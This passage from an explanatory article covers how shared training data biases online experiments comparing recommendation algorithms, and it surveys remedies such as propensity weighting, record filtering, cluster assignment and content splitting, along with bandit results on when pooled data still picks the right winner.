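2. If $p$ is the share of users in the treatment arm, weight each record by $e(x)/p$ when training the treatment model.
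3. Weight the same record by $(1-e(x))/(1-p)$ when training the control model.
4. Repeat as new data arrive.

Suppose each arm has half the users, and long videos make up 60% of the treatment's recommendations and 40% of the control's. The pooled log is 50% long videos. A record of a long video has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment arm, so its weight for the treatment model is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A record of a short video has a weight of 0.8. After weighting, long videos make up 60% of the treatment model's training data, as they would if it had trained only on data from its own arm.

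Separate training amounts to giving a model's own records a weight of $1/p$ and its rival's a weight of zero. Si proves that, of all weights that recover the right mix of data, those based on $e(x)$ vary the least. If both algorithms recommend the same videos, every weight is 1 and each model can use the whole log. If only the explorer shows the new video, records of that video get zero weight in the copier's training, so the copier can't learn from them.

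The classifier in Si's simulation was barely better than guessing, with a logarithmic loss of 0.96 compared with 1 for guessing. Yet weighting by its predictions removed over 90% of the bias in watch time. A difference in training data can be hard to detect in any single record and still shift a model over thousands of rounds of retraining. Even a better classifier would not have shown that the user split was faulty, because the site chose the recommended videos after assigning the users.

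The method still requires two recommendation models, plus the classifier. It also didn't eliminate false alarms, which reached 45% for the proportion of short videos. Its results come only from simulations with simple models, where estimating $e(x)$ is much easier than on a site with millions of items.

A cruder option is to discard the other model's records wherever the two models disagree. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Dable, an advertising company whose models choose an advertisement and bid for the space to show it. In a simulation, it measured how far each trained model's choices differed from those of a model that had served all the traffic alone. The distance was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 when the only records kept from the other model were those on which both models would have picked the same advertisement. That filter kept 22%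 of the other model's records.

They also built such a reference model in production, by letting one model serve all of an advertiser's traffic on one exchange for two days. The reference model's later cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 and 10.74 for models trained on pooled and separate data, and 20.02 for one trained with a filter on bids. The aim is to match the reference, so a lower cost is not a better result. A company could measure the bias this way, but this comparison lasted only three days, and the 95% interval for the reference model alone ran from 13.33 to 32.16. The test is too small to establish which remedy works best.

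### Assigning whole clusters of users

A site can also keep the pooled log and reduce how much the arms learn from each other by grouping users with similar tastes into clusters and assigning each cluster to one algorithm. In Brennan and colleagues' model, only links between users in different clusters then cause bias. In the example with viewing times, if these links carry 20% of the weight, the experiment measures a loss of 1.6 minutes, which is closer to the true loss of 2 minutes than the estimate from separate training. If they carry over half the weight, separate training is better.

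Clustering doesn't reduce the data available to the models, but it makes the results less precise because the site randomly assigns fewer units, as in a split by patient. With a million users in 100 clusters, a correlation of only 0.01 between users in the same cluster would make the standard error about ten times as large as with individual assignment.

Switching all users back and forth between the algorithms avoids having to find clusters. But a user may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the other, and demand changes over time, as it does for umbrellas in a rainy season.

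### Dividing the content as well

Even with separate training, a new video that becomes popular in one arm can appear in the other. This matters if the site wants to know whether an algorithm helps new videos find an audience. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes Google's solution of giving each arm its own users and videos. The shares of users and videos are usually equal. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), for example, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, so that the test resembles a full launch on a smaller scale. *Online Matching* (2023) instead divides the videos into ten slices and shows one slice to 6% of users.

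In Brennan and colleagues' main simulations, this joint division reduced the bias more than separate training or clustering did. But in one comparison, it was the most biased design when users' tastes were strongly clustered.

Its main drawback is that users have less to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by running the same algorithm in every arm. Two arms each had 10% of viewers, but one could show them new content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. In the second arm, people spent 12.3% less time viewing new content and finished 19.0% fewer stories. With 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%. The balance checks had all passed. The user counts matched the plan, and the arms had differed by no more than about 1% in the week before the test.

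Shen and colleagues explain the loss by considering the best item available to a viewer. Suppose the chance that an item's appeal exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. The best of $n$ items then has an expected appeal proportional to $n^{1/\alpha}$. If an experiment keeps a share $q$ of the items, the loss is

$$1 - \frac{(qn)^{1/\alpha}}{n^{1/\alpha}} = 1 - q^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, keeping a tenth of the items reduces the appeal by 21%, however many items the site has. If very appealing items are rarer than this formula assumes, the loss shrinks as the number of items grows, but often slowly. With an exponential distribution, it falls from 24% with ten thousand items to 16% with a million.

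From Snap's data, they calculate that limiting the loss in viewing time to 5% would require 47% of viewers and creators in each arm. Limiting the loss in finished stories to 5% would require 62%, which is impossible with two arms. Their formula also underestimated the losses in the smallest arm. The loss mostly cancels when both arms have the same share of the content, so it need not bias the comparison. But the test then measures how the algorithms perform with a worse selection of content than they would have after launch.

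### When a shared log still picks the right winner

All these remedies have drawbacks, and a company may need to know only which algorithm is better. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) examine when an experiment with pooled data correctly identifies the better algorithm. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several items to show and learns only about the items it shows. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always showing the best item.

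Li and colleagues find that pooling data preserves the correct ranking of the two algorithms if the worse one underperforms because it explores too much, but reverses the ranking if it underperforms because it explores too little.

They prove the reversal for the greedy algorithm, which always shows the item with the best average so far. Suppose users like one item 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the algorithm starts by showing each item once. There is a 4% chance that the user shown the better item dislikes it and the user shown the worse item likes it. The better item then has an average of zero, while the worse item's average stays above zero, so the algorithm shows the worse item forever. This loses an average of 0.6 likes per later user, so the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, $T$.

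With pooled data, the rival keeps showing the better item, which corrects that item's record. The greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a constant, however many users arrive. The rival still explores, so its regret keeps growing and it looks worse. This result requires that, with high probability, the number of times the rival shows the best item grows at least in proportion to $\log T$. Most reasonable algorithms show it far more often than that.

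The proof that pooling preserves the right winner covers two families of algorithms. One recommends at random with a probability that declines over time, and the other gives a bonus to items with few records. In both, a parameter $a$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of exploration, and regret grows like $T^a$, or like $\log T$ if $a = 0$. The algorithm with the larger $a$ loses the comparison because it explores too much with or without the other algorithm's data.

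These results concern average regret over many repetitions, and they assume that all users have the same tastes and don't influence one another. Personalisation could weaken the bias, because a model that learned only from each user's own history would gain nothing from the other model's users.

A company often doesn't know in advance whether an algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues therefore suggest watching the average result for all users while gradually moving more of them to the apparent winner. If that average gets worse, the apparent winner may have depended on the other algorithm's data.

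The problem can stay hidden until almost no users are left on the algorithm that explores. In their simulation of the greedy algorithm against one that explores, total regret rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of the users. In the example with two videos, the site's click rate would keep rising as users moved to the copier, as long as the explorer had enough users to discover the new video. It would fall to 10% only when the explorer had none. A test with half the users in each arm, which Zheng and Zhao recommend as a closer approximation to a full launch, would not reveal the problem. Keeping a few percent of users on the explorer after the launch would not reveal it either, because their clicks would still train the copier.
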